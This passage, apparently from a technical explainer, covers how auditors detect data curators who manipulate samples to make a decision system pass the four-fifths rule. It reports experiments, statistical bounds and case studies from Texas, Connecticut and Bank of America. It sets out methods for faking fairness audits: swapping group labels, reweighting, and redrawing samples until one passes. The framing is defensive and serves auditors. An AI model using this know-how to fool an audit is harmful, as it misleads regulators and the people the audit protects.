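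### Seven datasets and seven tests

Lafargue and colleagues have run the most thorough experiments on whether these tests work. They used seven datasets: Adult, five others on the US population, and a generated dataset on bank account fraud. They trained a neural network on each and set aside its decisions on new records, 5,000 for Adult and 20,000 for the others. All seven networks violated the four-fifths rule.

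They then altered the records with eight methods from the four families described earlier: two that reweight records, four that move them, the replacement method, and the compromise method, which they call matching and which copies other real records. They drew random samples from each altered file, each 10% or 20% of the size of the original file.

The supervisory authority had the complete original file, including decisions, and ran seven tests on each sample. It applied KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and MMD twice each, once to groups and decisions and once to the full records, and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on decisions alone. A sample counted as undetected only if it passed all seven tests.

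In the main experiment, they drew 100 samples for each setting and recorded the highest ratio that escaped detection. The table gives the best result from any of the eight methods:

| Dataset | Groups compared | Original ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | Disability | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
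| Public coverage | Disability | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | Age | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | Age | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | Sex | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | Sex | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The curator reached the threshold ratio of 0.8 undetected on three datasets: Income, Travel time and Bank account fraud. On the other four, the highest ratio the curator reached undetected was well below 0.8 at both sample sizes.

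Reweighting and matching were usually the hardest methods to detect. The tests easily detected the methods that move records. On Employment, Public coverage and Bank account fraud, the KL tests rejected every sample from those methods and from replacement. But on Adult, a 10% sample from replacement passed all seven tests with a ratio of 0.50, even though the full altered file has infinite KL divergence from the original. In 20% samples, only matching reached a ratio of 0.80 on Travel time, and only one version of reweighting reached it on Bank account fraud.

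The number of records in a sample probably matters more than the percentage of the dataset it covers. The ratio started at 0.30 on both Adult and Employment, but a 10% sample was 500 records for Adult and 2,000 for Employment. The curator raised the ratio by 0.24 on Adult and by only 0.07 on Employment, though other differences between the datasets may also have contributed. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a larger sample is the most effective way to limit manipulation. Testing one takes little time, since their slowest test took about half a minute on 4,000 records.

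The exact figures are uncertain. In a repeat of the experiment without the two MMD tests, some of the highest undetected ratios fell by up to 0.06. Removing tests cannot make detection easier, so those drops must be due to chance in the sampling. Leaving out MMD made a noticeable difference only for 20% samples of Bank account fraud, where the highest undetected ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.85. MMD therefore added little to the other five tests in these experiments.

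They also tried matching on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with networks that predicted attractiveness. The groups were people with and without heavy makeup, and the original ratios were 0.34 and 0.35. Because raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two faces are similar, the authority also compared summaries of each image taken from a neural network. With 10% samples, ratios of 0.95 or more went undetected by these tests in most settings. With 20% samples, the highest undetected ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7.

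### Small gaps and rare acceptances

Income and Travel time already had ratios close to 0.7, so the curator had to change very little. The power calculation shows the same effect. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the system accepts 47.5% of people overall, as in the 1,000-applicant table, but the true ratio is 0.75. The auditor would need about 11,700 records to detect a sample with a ratio of 0.80, 25 times as many as to detect the swaps.

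In the Bank account fraud dataset, the original ratio was 0.35, but only about 1% of decisions were positive. If the two groups were equal in size, a curator could raise the ratio to 0.80 by shifting about 0.4% of the records, and the auditor would need about 6,000 records to detect the change. With an acceptance rate of 47.5%, the same increase would require shifting about 18% of the records, and the auditor could detect it with about 70. A 10% sample of Bank account fraud contains only about 20 positive decisions, so moving a handful of them changes the ratio greatly.

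When a system selects very few people, as in hiring for a popular job, an auditor can learn more from the same number of records by requesting those of every accepted applicant and a random sample of the rejected ones. The auditor then weights the two groups to account for their different sampling rates.

### Why an earlier study was more pessimistic

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* concluded that this kind of fraud is very hard to detect, mainly because its auditor had no reference data on decisions. The authority in the later study could compare the acceptance rates directly.

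In the 2019 study's loan example, when the curator aimed for a 60% acceptance rate in both groups, tests on income flagged the stealthy samples no more often than honest ones. If the 200 reference records had included decisions, a chi-square test on the four combinations of group and decision would have detected the change about 38% of the time, or about 70% with a complete reference file.

Sample size mattered too. The few stealthy samples that escaped when Lafargue and colleagues tested the method on Adult were all 10% samples.

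### Redrawing until a sample passes

A curator who can run the auditor's tests in private can draw several samples and submit one that passes. If a test catches 80% of altered samples, a curator who draws ten has an 89% chance that at least one will pass undetected. The undetected ratios in the table already account for this, since each is the best of up to 100 draws. In settings where an undetected sample existed, the median draw on which the first one appeared was the fourth.

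Redrawing has limits, however, when the auditor knows the true shares of the four combinations, because any sample with a ratio of at least 0.8 must differ from those shares by a minimum amount. In the 1,000-applicant example, the sum in the chi-square formula is at least about 0.022 for such a sample, a minimum reached when the sample's acceptance rates are about 0.53 in A and 0.43 in B. Multiplied by n, this exceeds the threshold of 7.81 once the sample has more than about 350 records. Above that size, no sample can both satisfy the four-fifths rule and pass the test, however the curator selects the records. The 465-record test therefore protects the auditor better than its 80% detection rate suggests, because the altered samples that pass it all have ratios below 0.8.

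With a smaller sample, the curator doesn't need luck to pass. In a file of 200 records, with 53 of 100 people accepted from A and 43 of 100 from B, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.81 and the chi-square value is only 4.9.

An auditor who faces a dishonest curator should therefore choose a sample size large enough that no manipulated selection can pass, rather than one that gives a good chance of catching a random draw. With the Bonferroni correction for seven tests, that size is about 550 records in this example. Calculating it requires an estimate of the true acceptance rates, and the required size rises steeply as their ratio approaches 0.8. The calculation also covers only groups and decisions, so a curator can still redraw until the sample's features or labels look right.

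### Interpreting the result

A rejection means the supplied file is unlikely to be a random draw from the reference population. There are many innocent explanations. The file may cover different months, or a recruitment drive may have changed who applied. Someone may have removed incomplete records, counted withdrawn applications differently, or included extra people from a small group to make its rates more precise. In a very large file, the test can also detect a difference too small to matter. With 100,000 records, the four-way test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the ratio from 0.583 to 0.597.

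The auditor should therefore look at which shares changed. Including extra people from B alters the group sizes but not the acceptance rate within either group. A later period with stronger applicants would probably raise both acceptance rates. The swaps and the reweighting lower A's rate and raise B's while leaving the totals intact, which is harder to explain innocently. The auditor should then ask the curator how they drew the sample and request a new one that the auditor selects. If the new sample agrees with the reference, the problem was in the original selection. In the meantime, the auditor should not rely on the ratio from the rejected file.

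A pass is weak evidence if the sample is small. In the swapped file, 78% of 100-record samples would pass the four-way test. An auditor should therefore report the smallest change the test had a good chance of detecting, not just that it found no significant difference.

A stricter approach is to use an equivalence test, the subject of *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Where an ordinary test assumes that the two distributions are the same until the data show otherwise, an equivalence test assumes that they differ by more than a stated margin, and the file passes only if the data rule that out. If the auditor requires the gap in acceptance rates to be within 0.05 of the true gap, an honest curator would need to supply about 3,200 records for an 80% chance of passing. A smaller sample makes the file less likely to pass, so the curator no longer has an incentive to supply as few records as possible.

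Even a convincing pass applies only to the records and variables tested. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model that agrees with the audited one only on the records the auditor examined.

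## Checking records against an independent source

An auditor can also check records one at a time by finding the same person or event in a source that the curator does not control. This takes more work per record than a statistical test on the whole sample. But it doesn't require trusted data on everyone's decisions, and each mismatch is a specific record that the curator has to explain.

### Drawing and matching the records

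The auditor first obtains the complete file and keeps a copy, then draws records from it at random. A curator who knew which records the auditor would check could correct those and leave the rest altered.

For each record, the auditor looks for the same person or event in another source. For example, a court may hold its own copy of a traffic ticket. A credit bureau's record of a loan is a weaker check if the lender supplied it, because the same false entry may appear in both places.

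If no outside source exists, the auditor can contact the people in the sample and ask whether they applied, what the organisation decided and which group they belong to. This works well for race and sex, which people can report themselves. But some people won't reply, and the addresses often come from the curator. The auditor should count the record of anyone they can't reach as unresolved rather than correct, because otherwise a curator could protect false records by supplying false addresses.

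The auditor should decide what counts as a mismatch before looking at any results, because deciding afterwards makes it easy to dismiss real alterations as harmless differences. A date that is one day off may only mean that a clerk entered it late. A person may be listed as white in one source and Hispanic in another because the first treats Hispanic as an ethnicity rather than a race.

Looking up the curator's records in an outside source exposes invented and altered records but not missing ones. To find those, the auditor has to draw names from the outside source and look for them in the file. In the reweighted file described earlier, the curator disclosed genuine records of 826 of the 1,000 applicants. An auditor with a list of all 1,000 applicants who checked 16 names drawn at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the file.

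The absence of some people from the file proves little if the curator has said that the file is a sample. The auditor would need to ask the missing people what the organisation decided about them, because a random sample would leave out roughly equal shares of accepted and rejected people from both groups. In this example, the file leaves out 28% of the people accepted from A and 27% of those rejected from B, but only 2% of those rejected from A and none of those accepted from B.

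### How many records to check

If a share p of the file is false and the outside source is perfect, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one false one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 37 group swaps falsify 74 of the 1,000 records, so p is 0.074, and checking 39 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by p, so if 1% of the records were false, the auditor would need to check about 300. The size of the file hardly matters unless the auditor checks a large part of it.

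The chi-square test on groups and decisions needed about 465 records to have an 80% chance of detecting the same swaps. Matching needs far fewer because finding a single false record is enough to flag the dataset, whereas the test has to distinguish a shift in the totals from chance variation.

An auditor can do better still by checking the records that a dishonest curator would most want to falsify. In the swapped file, 62 qualified people appear as rejected members of A, and 37 of them really belong to B. Checking four of these 62 would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. It makes sense to split the checks between such records and a random sample, in case the curator falsified the data in another way.

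If the auditor checks 39 records and finds none false, they can be 95% confident that less than 7.4% of the file is false. That limit may be too loose when a system falls just short of a threshold. Suppose the system had accepted 300 of 500 people from A and 237 of 500 from B, a ratio of 0.79. Two swaps would bring the ratio above 0.8, and the auditor would have to check more than half the file to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four false records.

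### Ordinary recording errors

Real sources are not perfect, and honest clerks make mistakes. If 3% of honest records disagree with the outside source, an honest file has about a 70% chance of producing at least one mismatch in 39 checks. The auditor therefore has to count mismatches and compare the total with what ordinary error would produce. The table shows how many checks the auditor needs to have a 95% chance of flagging the swapped file while flagging at most 5% of honest ones:

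| Honest records that disagree with the source | Records to check | Mismatches that count as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 1 or more |
| 3% | 130 | 8 or more |
| 10% | 350 | 45 or more |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the ordinary error rate. An auditor might estimate it from earlier years or from similar organisations, but not from the file being audited, where ordinary and deliberate errors are mixed. Careless record-keeping also makes deliberate changes harder to find, because it raises the ordinary error rate.

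### Why the pattern matters more than the count

Random errors in the group records raise the disparate-impact ratio much less than the same number of deliberate ones, because they fall on different people. The table compares the 37 swaps with 74 random errors, 37 from each group:

| True group and decision | People | Wrong group recorded, 37 swaps | Wrong group recorded, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
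| A, accepted | 300 | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| A, rejected | 200 | 0% | 7.4% |
| B, accepted | 175 | 0% | 7.4% |
| B, rejected | 325 | 11.4% | 7.4% |

The auditor should sort people by their group in the outside source, as the table does, rather than in the curator's file. Random errors produce equal error rates across groups only if the auditor sorts people by true group.

A few mismatches can be enough to reveal the pattern. An error makes the system look fairer if it moves an accepted person from A to B or a rejected person from B to A. Of the 1,000 applicants, 625 are either accepted members of A or rejected members of B, so about 62.5% of random errors would make the system look fairer. The chance that seven random errors would all do so is about 4%. In the swapped file every error does, and the auditor would find seven after checking about 95 records.

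A higher error rate for one group is common and can be innocent. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner told ProPublica that American police generally distinguish Black from white drivers well in their records but wrongly classify many Hispanic people as white. An innocent explanation is harder to find when the error rate within a group also depends on the decision being audited.

### Texas: errors that depend on the outcome

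The best-documented cases of false or missing group records involve monitoring data, the statistics that organisations have to keep so that others can check for discrimination. Employees corrupted these data in Texas, in Connecticut and at Bank of America. None of these cases shows an optimised attack on a machine-learning audit, and there seems to be no public record of one, although a successful attack might never be discovered.

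Texas law requires state troopers to record the race or ethnicity of drivers they stop. In November 2015 the television station KXAN reported that troopers had recorded large numbers of minority drivers, most of them Hispanic, as white. The state's public safety director told lawmakers that troopers could end the errors by asking drivers their race or ethnicity, according to the Texas Tribune (2015), and the department soon required them to ask.

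In *Not so black and white*, Luh (2022) investigated whether some troopers had misrecorded drivers' race to hide bias. A common test for bias in police searches compares hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs or other contraband, across racial groups. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, troopers may be searching Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds. A trooper can make the Hispanic hit rate look higher by recording Hispanic drivers as white when a search finds nothing.

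No source gave the drivers' true ethnicity, so Luh estimated it from their names and addresses. Luh changed a driver's ethnicity to Hispanic if census data gave the surname more than a 90% chance of being Hispanic and the driver lived either in a ZIP code that was more than 75% Hispanic or in a Spanish-speaking country. Luh then compared the estimates with the troopers' entries, separately for failed and successful searches, adjusting for factors such as the time of the stop, the county and the vehicle.

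The trooper's entry differed from the estimate in about 26% of searches of drivers whom the method classed as Hispanic. That figure alone does not show dishonesty, because surnames and addresses are imperfect guides and troopers make honest mistakes. But mismatches were 2.3 percentage points more common when the search had failed, and errors unrelated to the outcome of the search cannot explain that difference.

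The difference is small compared with the overall error rate, so most of the mismatches were probably not attempts to hide bias. The difference could also arise without falsification, because a successful search is more likely to end up in court, and that prospect could make an honest trooper record ethnicity more carefully. Luh assumes that troopers would falsify only failed searches, since someone might notice a false entry in court.

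This explanation accounts less easily for what happened after the rule changed. Once troopers had to ask, the recorded Hispanic hit rate of the troopers the method had rated most biased fell by 10 percentage points relative to that of their unbiased colleagues. Before the change, a trooper whose estimated bias was one standard deviation higher had a Hispanic hit rate about 17% higher, compared with an average of 34%. The misrecording therefore made the most biased troopers look better on a test meant to detect bias.

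The method is much less reliable for judging individual troopers. The average trooper was about 4 percentage points more likely to misrecord a failed search than a successful one. But because few troopers had searched many Hispanic drivers, the typical standard error of an individual estimate was about 50 points. An auditor could use such estimates to decide whose records to check, but not to accuse anyone.

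### Connecticut: matching in both directions

When Connecticut's state police stop drivers, they have to report the drivers' race and ethnicity to a racial profiling database. In 2018 an internal investigation found that four troopers had falsified data. They had invented hundreds of tickets to win better assignments, pay and promotions, according to CT Mirror. No driver received a fake ticket, because the troopers only entered the details into a computer system.

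After journalists revealed the case, researchers at the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared more than 800,000 infraction records from 2014 to 2021, submitted by 1,301 troopers, with the court system's own records. A record found only in the profiling database might describe a stop that never happened, while one found only in the court system was a real infraction that nobody had reported.

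In June 2023 they reported that they could not corroborate at least 25,966 records, about 3% of the total, and that the number of false records might exceed 58,000. Records missing from the court system were more likely to describe white drivers, while infractions missing from the profiling database were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Together, these errors made it look as if troopers ticketed more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they did.

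The researchers also tolerated some mismatches. They flagged an officer only if, in a single year, more than eight of the officer's records were possibly false and these made up more than 20% of the officer's total. This rule flagged 130 current and former officers. It allowed for ordinary error, but it also meant that busy officers could have many mismatches without being flagged. Someone who submitted 1,000 records in a year could have had 200 that matched nothing.

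The governor then appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out whether the false entries were deliberate. According to CT Mirror, her team concluded in February 2024 that 74 of the 81 flagged officers still serving were unlikely to have engaged in intentional misconduct. The other seven may have falsified records intentionally. The team found no evidence that any officer had meant to skew the racial statistics, and it attributed most of the discrepancies to carelessness, dispatchers' errors and faulty equipment. It also criticised the state police for failing to act on signs of a wider problem in 2018.

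The police union and the auditors both claimed vindication. The union called the audit "rushed" and "sloppy", while Ken Barone, who led it, told Connecticut Public (*Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings'*, 2024) that his group had said only that the 25,966 records had a high likelihood of being false or inaccurate. The two reports are largely compatible because they addressed different questions. Barone's group found that the records didn't match but did not try to establish intent, and Daly's team concluded that most of the flagged officers had probably not lied. The 25,966 records are therefore uncorroborated but not proven to be fabricated.

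One weakness of Daly's conclusions about intent is that they depend on matching done by the state police, the organisation under investigation. Government Technology's *Critics Question Quality of Connecticut Ticket Data Probe* (2024) reports that her team relied on the police to search the flagged officers' records for innocent explanations. The police "reconciled" 89 of the 130 officers, meaning they explained enough of each officer's mismatches to bring the officer below the threshold, but not necessarily all of them. They could not reconcile 29, and 12 retired officers were still under review. Daly's team interviewed ten of the officers whose mismatches the police considered unintentional and judged the process appropriate.

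Retired officers, including the four with the most suspect records, did not have to cooperate, and only three spoke to the team voluntarily. Daly's team also did not investigate whether officers had deliberately failed to report stops, even though the unreported infractions were more likely to involve minority drivers. In June 2024 the state's public safety commissioner said a further police investigation was nearing completion, according to DESPP's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024).

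The dispute over intent matters for disciplining officers but much less for deciding whether to trust the statistics. Careless entries that overstate the number of white drivers distort a comparison between groups just as much as deliberate ones.

### Bank of America: answers that nobody asked for

American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. Applicants may decline to answer, and the lender then records that they did not provide the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that some Bank of America loan officers had not asked for the information and had recorded that the applicant declined.

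The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) describes how the share of applications without this information rose and fell with the bank's own monitoring:

| Date | What the bank was doing | Information not provided |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Beginning to monitor individual loan officers each month | 13% |
| Early 2016 | Still monitoring | 6% |
| Within a year of stopping | Not monitoring | 9% |
| Early 2020 | Not monitoring | 17% |

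In 2020, after a single customer complained, the bank looked at individual officers and found 113 who had recorded a refusal on every application they took between January and March. It later found about 290 more who had done the same in some three-month period between 2016 and 2021.

Such a record is hard to explain by chance. If each applicant independently has a 17% chance of declining, an officer who takes five applications has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of five refusals. An officer who takes only one or two applications could easily have every applicant refuse, so an auditor should look at the number of applications as well as the percentage.

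The bank restarted its monitoring in 2020 and began recording these officers' calls in 2021, and the rate quickly fell to near its earlier level. But when the bank audited calls in 2023 for which officers had reported collecting the information, it found that some officers had still not asked for it.

In November 2023 the bank agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that it had properly collected the data for more than 99% of applications in the years under review. That claim is hard to reconcile with a rate that nearly tripled after monitoring stopped and fell back when it resumed, unless applicants' own choices account for most of the change. In June 2025 the CFPB ended the order because the bank had met its obligations, according to the *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025).

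The bureau did not find that loan officers had skipped the question to hide discrimination. But missing answers can hide it if they are concentrated among the disadvantaged group's rejected applicants. In the 1,000-applicant example, a curator could mark the group as "not provided" for 136 of B's 325 rejected applicants. If the auditor dropped those records, B's acceptance rate would rise from 35% to 48% and the disparate-impact ratio from 0.583 to 0.80, even though no record would list a false group.

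An auditor who checks only records with a group filled in will miss this. The sample also has to include people whose records have no group, and the auditor has to find out whether anyone asked them for it, either by asking them or by listening to the call.

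## What the supplied data cannot reveal

Statistical tests and record matching both rely on trusted information about individual people. Many auditors lack this information, so they cannot answer some questions however carefully they study the curator's file.

### What totals alone allow

Suppose an auditor of the 1,000-applicant system trusts only that half the applicants belong to group B and that the system accepted 47.5% of all applicants. The 475 accepted people could all belong to A, which would make B's acceptance rate 0, or all to B, which would make it 475/500 = 0.95. Any split in between is also possible, so the disparate-impact ratio could be anything from 0 to 1.

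The general rule is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality:

max[0, P(Ŷ = 1) + P(S = B) − 1] ≤ P(Ŷ = 1, S = B) ≤ min[P(Ŷ = 1), P(S = B)]

The middle term is the share of all applicants who belong to B and were accepted. Dividing it by B's share of applicants gives B's acceptance rate. If B made up only 10% of applicants, its rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

Totals can show whether the ratio is below 0.8 only in extreme cases. If the system had accepted 90% of applicants, for example, B's rate and the ratio would both have to be at least 0.8, whatever the group records showed.

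### Adding information about features and groups

An auditor can often learn P(S | X), the probability of group membership given a person's features, from a census or another public source. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study an auditor with two datasets that cannot be joined person by person. One contains only decisions and features such as surname and address, while the other contains only group membership and the same features. Kallus, Mao and Zhou apply the inequality separately to each set of people with the same features, then add up the results.

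Suppose the 1,000 applicants come from two districts of 500 people each. B makes up 80% of the first district and 20% of the second, and the system accepted 200 people from the first and 275 from the second. Only 100 people in the first district belong to A, so at least 100 of the 200 accepted there must belong to B. In the second district, between 0 and 100 of those accepted could belong to B. In total, the system accepted between 100 and 300 of the 500 members of B, a rate between 0.20 and 0.60.

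| B's share of each district | Accepted in each district | B's possible acceptance rate | Possible gap (A's rate minus B's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 237 and 238 | 0 to 0.95 | −0.95 to 0.95 |
| 80% and 20% | 200 and 275 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 96% and 4% | 180 and 295 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.31 |

The true gap is 0.25 in every row, but the last row is the only one in which the auditor can prove that the system favoured A. In that row, the ratio cannot exceed 0.73, and the system cannot have accepted more than 200 members of B. The file with the 37 group swaps lists 212 accepted members of B, so the auditor could show that the file is false without a trusted record of anyone's group, as long as the curator had not also changed addresses or decisions.

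Kallus and colleagues prove that no amount of data can reveal the exact gap if some people's features determine neither their group nor their decision. They tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. The possible ranges were wide, and all of them included both the true gap and zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have done little to narrow the ranges. The ranges were much narrower in a second case study, on doses of the drug warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well.

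To get a single figure, an auditor has to add an assumption, commonly that decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same features. In the example with districts that are 80% and 20% B, this gives an acceptance rate of 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.43 for B and 0.52 for A. The estimated ratio is 0.83, so the system passes the four-fifths rule although the true ratio is 0.583. The assumption rules out unequal treatment within a district, which is where all the discrimination in this example occurs.

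An auditor can also assign each person to their most likely group. Here that gives rates of 0.40 and 0.55, a ratio of 0.73, which is closer but still too high. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the first method understates disparity when errors in predicted race are correlated with the outcome, while the second can err in either direction, depending on the cutoff for assigning a group.

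### Errors in inferring groups from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often infer it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood and of people who share their surname. The CFPB used it in a case over car loans against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

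Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had reported their own race. It classed 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White, or 32%. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance price for their ZIP code, age and gender, and measured how much more each group paid than White voters:

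| Group | Monthly gap, self-reported race | Monthly gap, inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |

Misclassified White people make each minority group look more like the White group, which on its own would have cut the measured gap for Black voters to $1.71. But the errors also depend on where people live, as do insurance prices, and for Black voters this second effect widened the gap by more than the first narrowed it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that inferred race always understates a disparity.

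Errors in race inferred from surnames can also depend on sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that, in six states, the version of the method that also uses first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. Much of the difference came from women who shared the surname of a partner of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same new surname, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

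These women also differed politically from other women of their race, so the errors did not average out and nearly doubled the estimated gap between Asian men and women in party support. Dasanaike's formula for the bias multiplies three things: how common such surnames are in the group, how much they reduce the chance of a correct classification, and how much the women who have them differ from the rest. Combined with census data on intermarriage, the formula implies that the bias is largest for small groups. A lending audit could have the same problem if these women's approval rates differ from those of other women in their group.

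### A limit on every statistical test

An auditor with trusted records of groups and decisions can do much better, but a small sample still limits what any test can achieve. A test can make two errors: a false alarm on an honest file, or a miss on an altered one. The probability of a miss is 1 minus the probability of flagging an altered file, so

false alarm + miss = 1 − [P(flag | altered) − P(flag | honest)]

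The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two error probabilities therefore sum to at least 1 − TV. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this bound and shows that the best test, which compares how probable the file is under each distribution, reaches it.

For a single record, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The 37 swaps change the share of each of the four combinations of group and decision by 0.037, so TV is 0.074. With one record, the errors sum to at least 0.926, so the auditor can do little better than guess.

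TV is awkward to calculate for a whole file, but KL divergence simply adds up over independent records. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. In the form given in *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023), TV for n records is at most √(n × KL / 2), and so

false alarm + miss ≥ 1 − √(n × KL / 2)

Changing the ratio from 0.583 to 0.806 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0115 per record. With 20 records, any test's false-positive and false-negative rates sum to at least 1 − √0.115 = 0.66. Any test that flags 5% of unaltered files must therefore miss at least 61% of altered ones.

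The limit fades as the sample grows because every record adds evidence. Beyond about 175 records, the formula gives a negative number and no longer rules anything out. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) gives another form, in which the errors sum to at least half of e^(−n × KL). This never reaches zero but shrinks exponentially. The table shows the better of the two limits, along with the approximate result for the best possible test:

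| Records | Errors must sum to at least | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 465 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.02 |

The best possible test requires the auditor to know exactly what the curator changed. An auditor can use the chi-square test without knowing this, but its error rates sum to 0.25 at 465 records.

The limit also depends on which columns the auditor can compare. With trusted outcome labels, the swaps have a KL divergence of 0.035 per record, and the minimum sum of the false-alarm and miss rates at 20 records falls from 0.66 to 0.41.

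### Small groups and intersections

A large file gives little protection to a small group, because only the records of that group's members show how the system treated them. Suppose the system accepted 35% of older women in B, and an altered file shows 48%. The KL divergence between these two rates is about 0.036 per woman. If the file contains 30 of these women, then for any test of their acceptance rate, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed alteration add up to at least 0.27, even if the auditor knows the true rate. If older women in B make up 0.5% of applicants, the auditor needs a file of about 6,000 people to get 30 of them.

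Even an unaltered file may contain too few people to show a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a subgroup the system would have to reject for the result to be statistically significant. For very small subgroups, even rejecting everyone would not be enough. In the 1,000-applicant example, the overall rejection rate is 52.5%, so the chance that all four members of a four-person subgroup would be rejected is 7.6%. An auditor using the 5% level could not call that significant. With five people, the chance is 4.0%, which is below the threshold.

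Real audits often run into this problem. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit of clinical risk models with 78 subgroups. In the paper's simulations, an audit with 8,000 patients per group had a 73% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05. No subgroup in the actual audit was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested a method for finding disparities in subgroups. The method confirmed a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and in about 95% when it had 120. Larger gaps can be confirmed with fewer people. The paper recommends treating a subgroup as unresolved, rather than fair, when the data cannot confirm a disparity. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the decision procedure works and which features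 it uses.

### Two populations that produce the same file

More records do not help if the curator's file is all the auditor has. Suppose one lender accepts 60% of A and 35% of B, as in the original table, and its curator makes the 37 swaps. A second lender actually accepts 52.6% of A and 42.4% of B, and its curator is honest. If the second lender's applicants also have the same features, labels and groups that appear in the first lender's altered file, the two files are identical.

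Any procedure that uses only the file must treat both lenders the same way. An auditor who flags the file accuses the honest lender, and one who passes it clears the dishonest lender. Because the total variation distance between the two files is zero, the probabilities of these two errors sum to at least 1 at every sample size. Tossing a coin achieves that minimum, since the auditor would be wrong about each lender half the time.

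Celis and colleagues use this argument to prove limits on training with false group records. They construct several populations such that an adversary who changes a fraction η of the group records can make a sample from one look like a sample from another. Each population has a good classifier, but no classifier is good for all of them. A developer who sees only the altered data cannot tell which population it came from, so any training method fails on at least one. For sufficiently flexible models and a target disparate-impact ratio of 1, they prove that no method that guarantees any level of fairness can also guarantee an error rate less than η above the best fair model's. Their own method guarantees a margin of about 2η, so a better method could reduce that margin by at most about half.

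The argument works only if both populations are plausible. In the example with two districts that are 96% and 4% B, trusted figures on where each group lives show that at most 200 members of B can have been accepted, which rules out the second lender's population. If the districts are instead 80% and 20% B, the auditor's bounds on B's acceptance rate are consistent with both lenders.

### Random and targeted errors in group records

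An auditor who knows the rate of random errors in the group records can correct for them. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, consider a system that protects privacy by deliberately recording the wrong group for some people, chosen at random regardless of their features or outcome.

Suppose each applicant's recorded group has a 10% chance of being wrong. The recorded acceptance rates would be about 0.575 for A and 0.375 for B. The groups are the same size, so each recorded group is 90% its own members and 10% members of the other. If a and b are the true rates, then

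0.9a + 0.1b = 0.575

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.375

The solution is a = 0.60 and b = 0.35, the true rates. Mozannar and colleagues do the same for any number of groups and for measures that use the outcome label. They also prove that if the classifier doesn't use the recorded group, random errors of this kind cannot make an unfair system look exactly fair in a large enough sample.

Small groups make this correction less reliable. Mozannar and colleagues give a guaranteed limit on the error for equalized odds, which depends on how common the rarest combination of group and outcome label is. If that combination becomes half as common, the auditor needs 16 times as many records for the same guarantee.

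The correction fails badly when someone has chosen whose group to change. Even if an auditor of the swapped file knew that exactly 7.4% of the groups were wrong, assuming that the errors were random would give corrected rates of 0.535 for A and 0.415 for B. Their ratio is 0.78, which is below 0.8 but far from the true 0.583. With the 62 swaps, the recorded rates are almost equal, so the corrected rates are too.

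To undo targeted errors, the auditor would need separate error rates for accepted and rejected people in each group, and the altered file does not contain those rates. Inferring race from names can cause the same problem without any dishonesty, because the errors it produces can also be related to the outcome.

### When manipulation is really undetectable

Claims that a manipulation is undetectable depend on what the auditor is assumed to know. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* claims "undetectability" for its method only against an auditor who has no independent records of decisions. Lafargue and colleagues call a sample undetected if it passes their seven tests, so a larger sample or a different test could still expose the manipulation.

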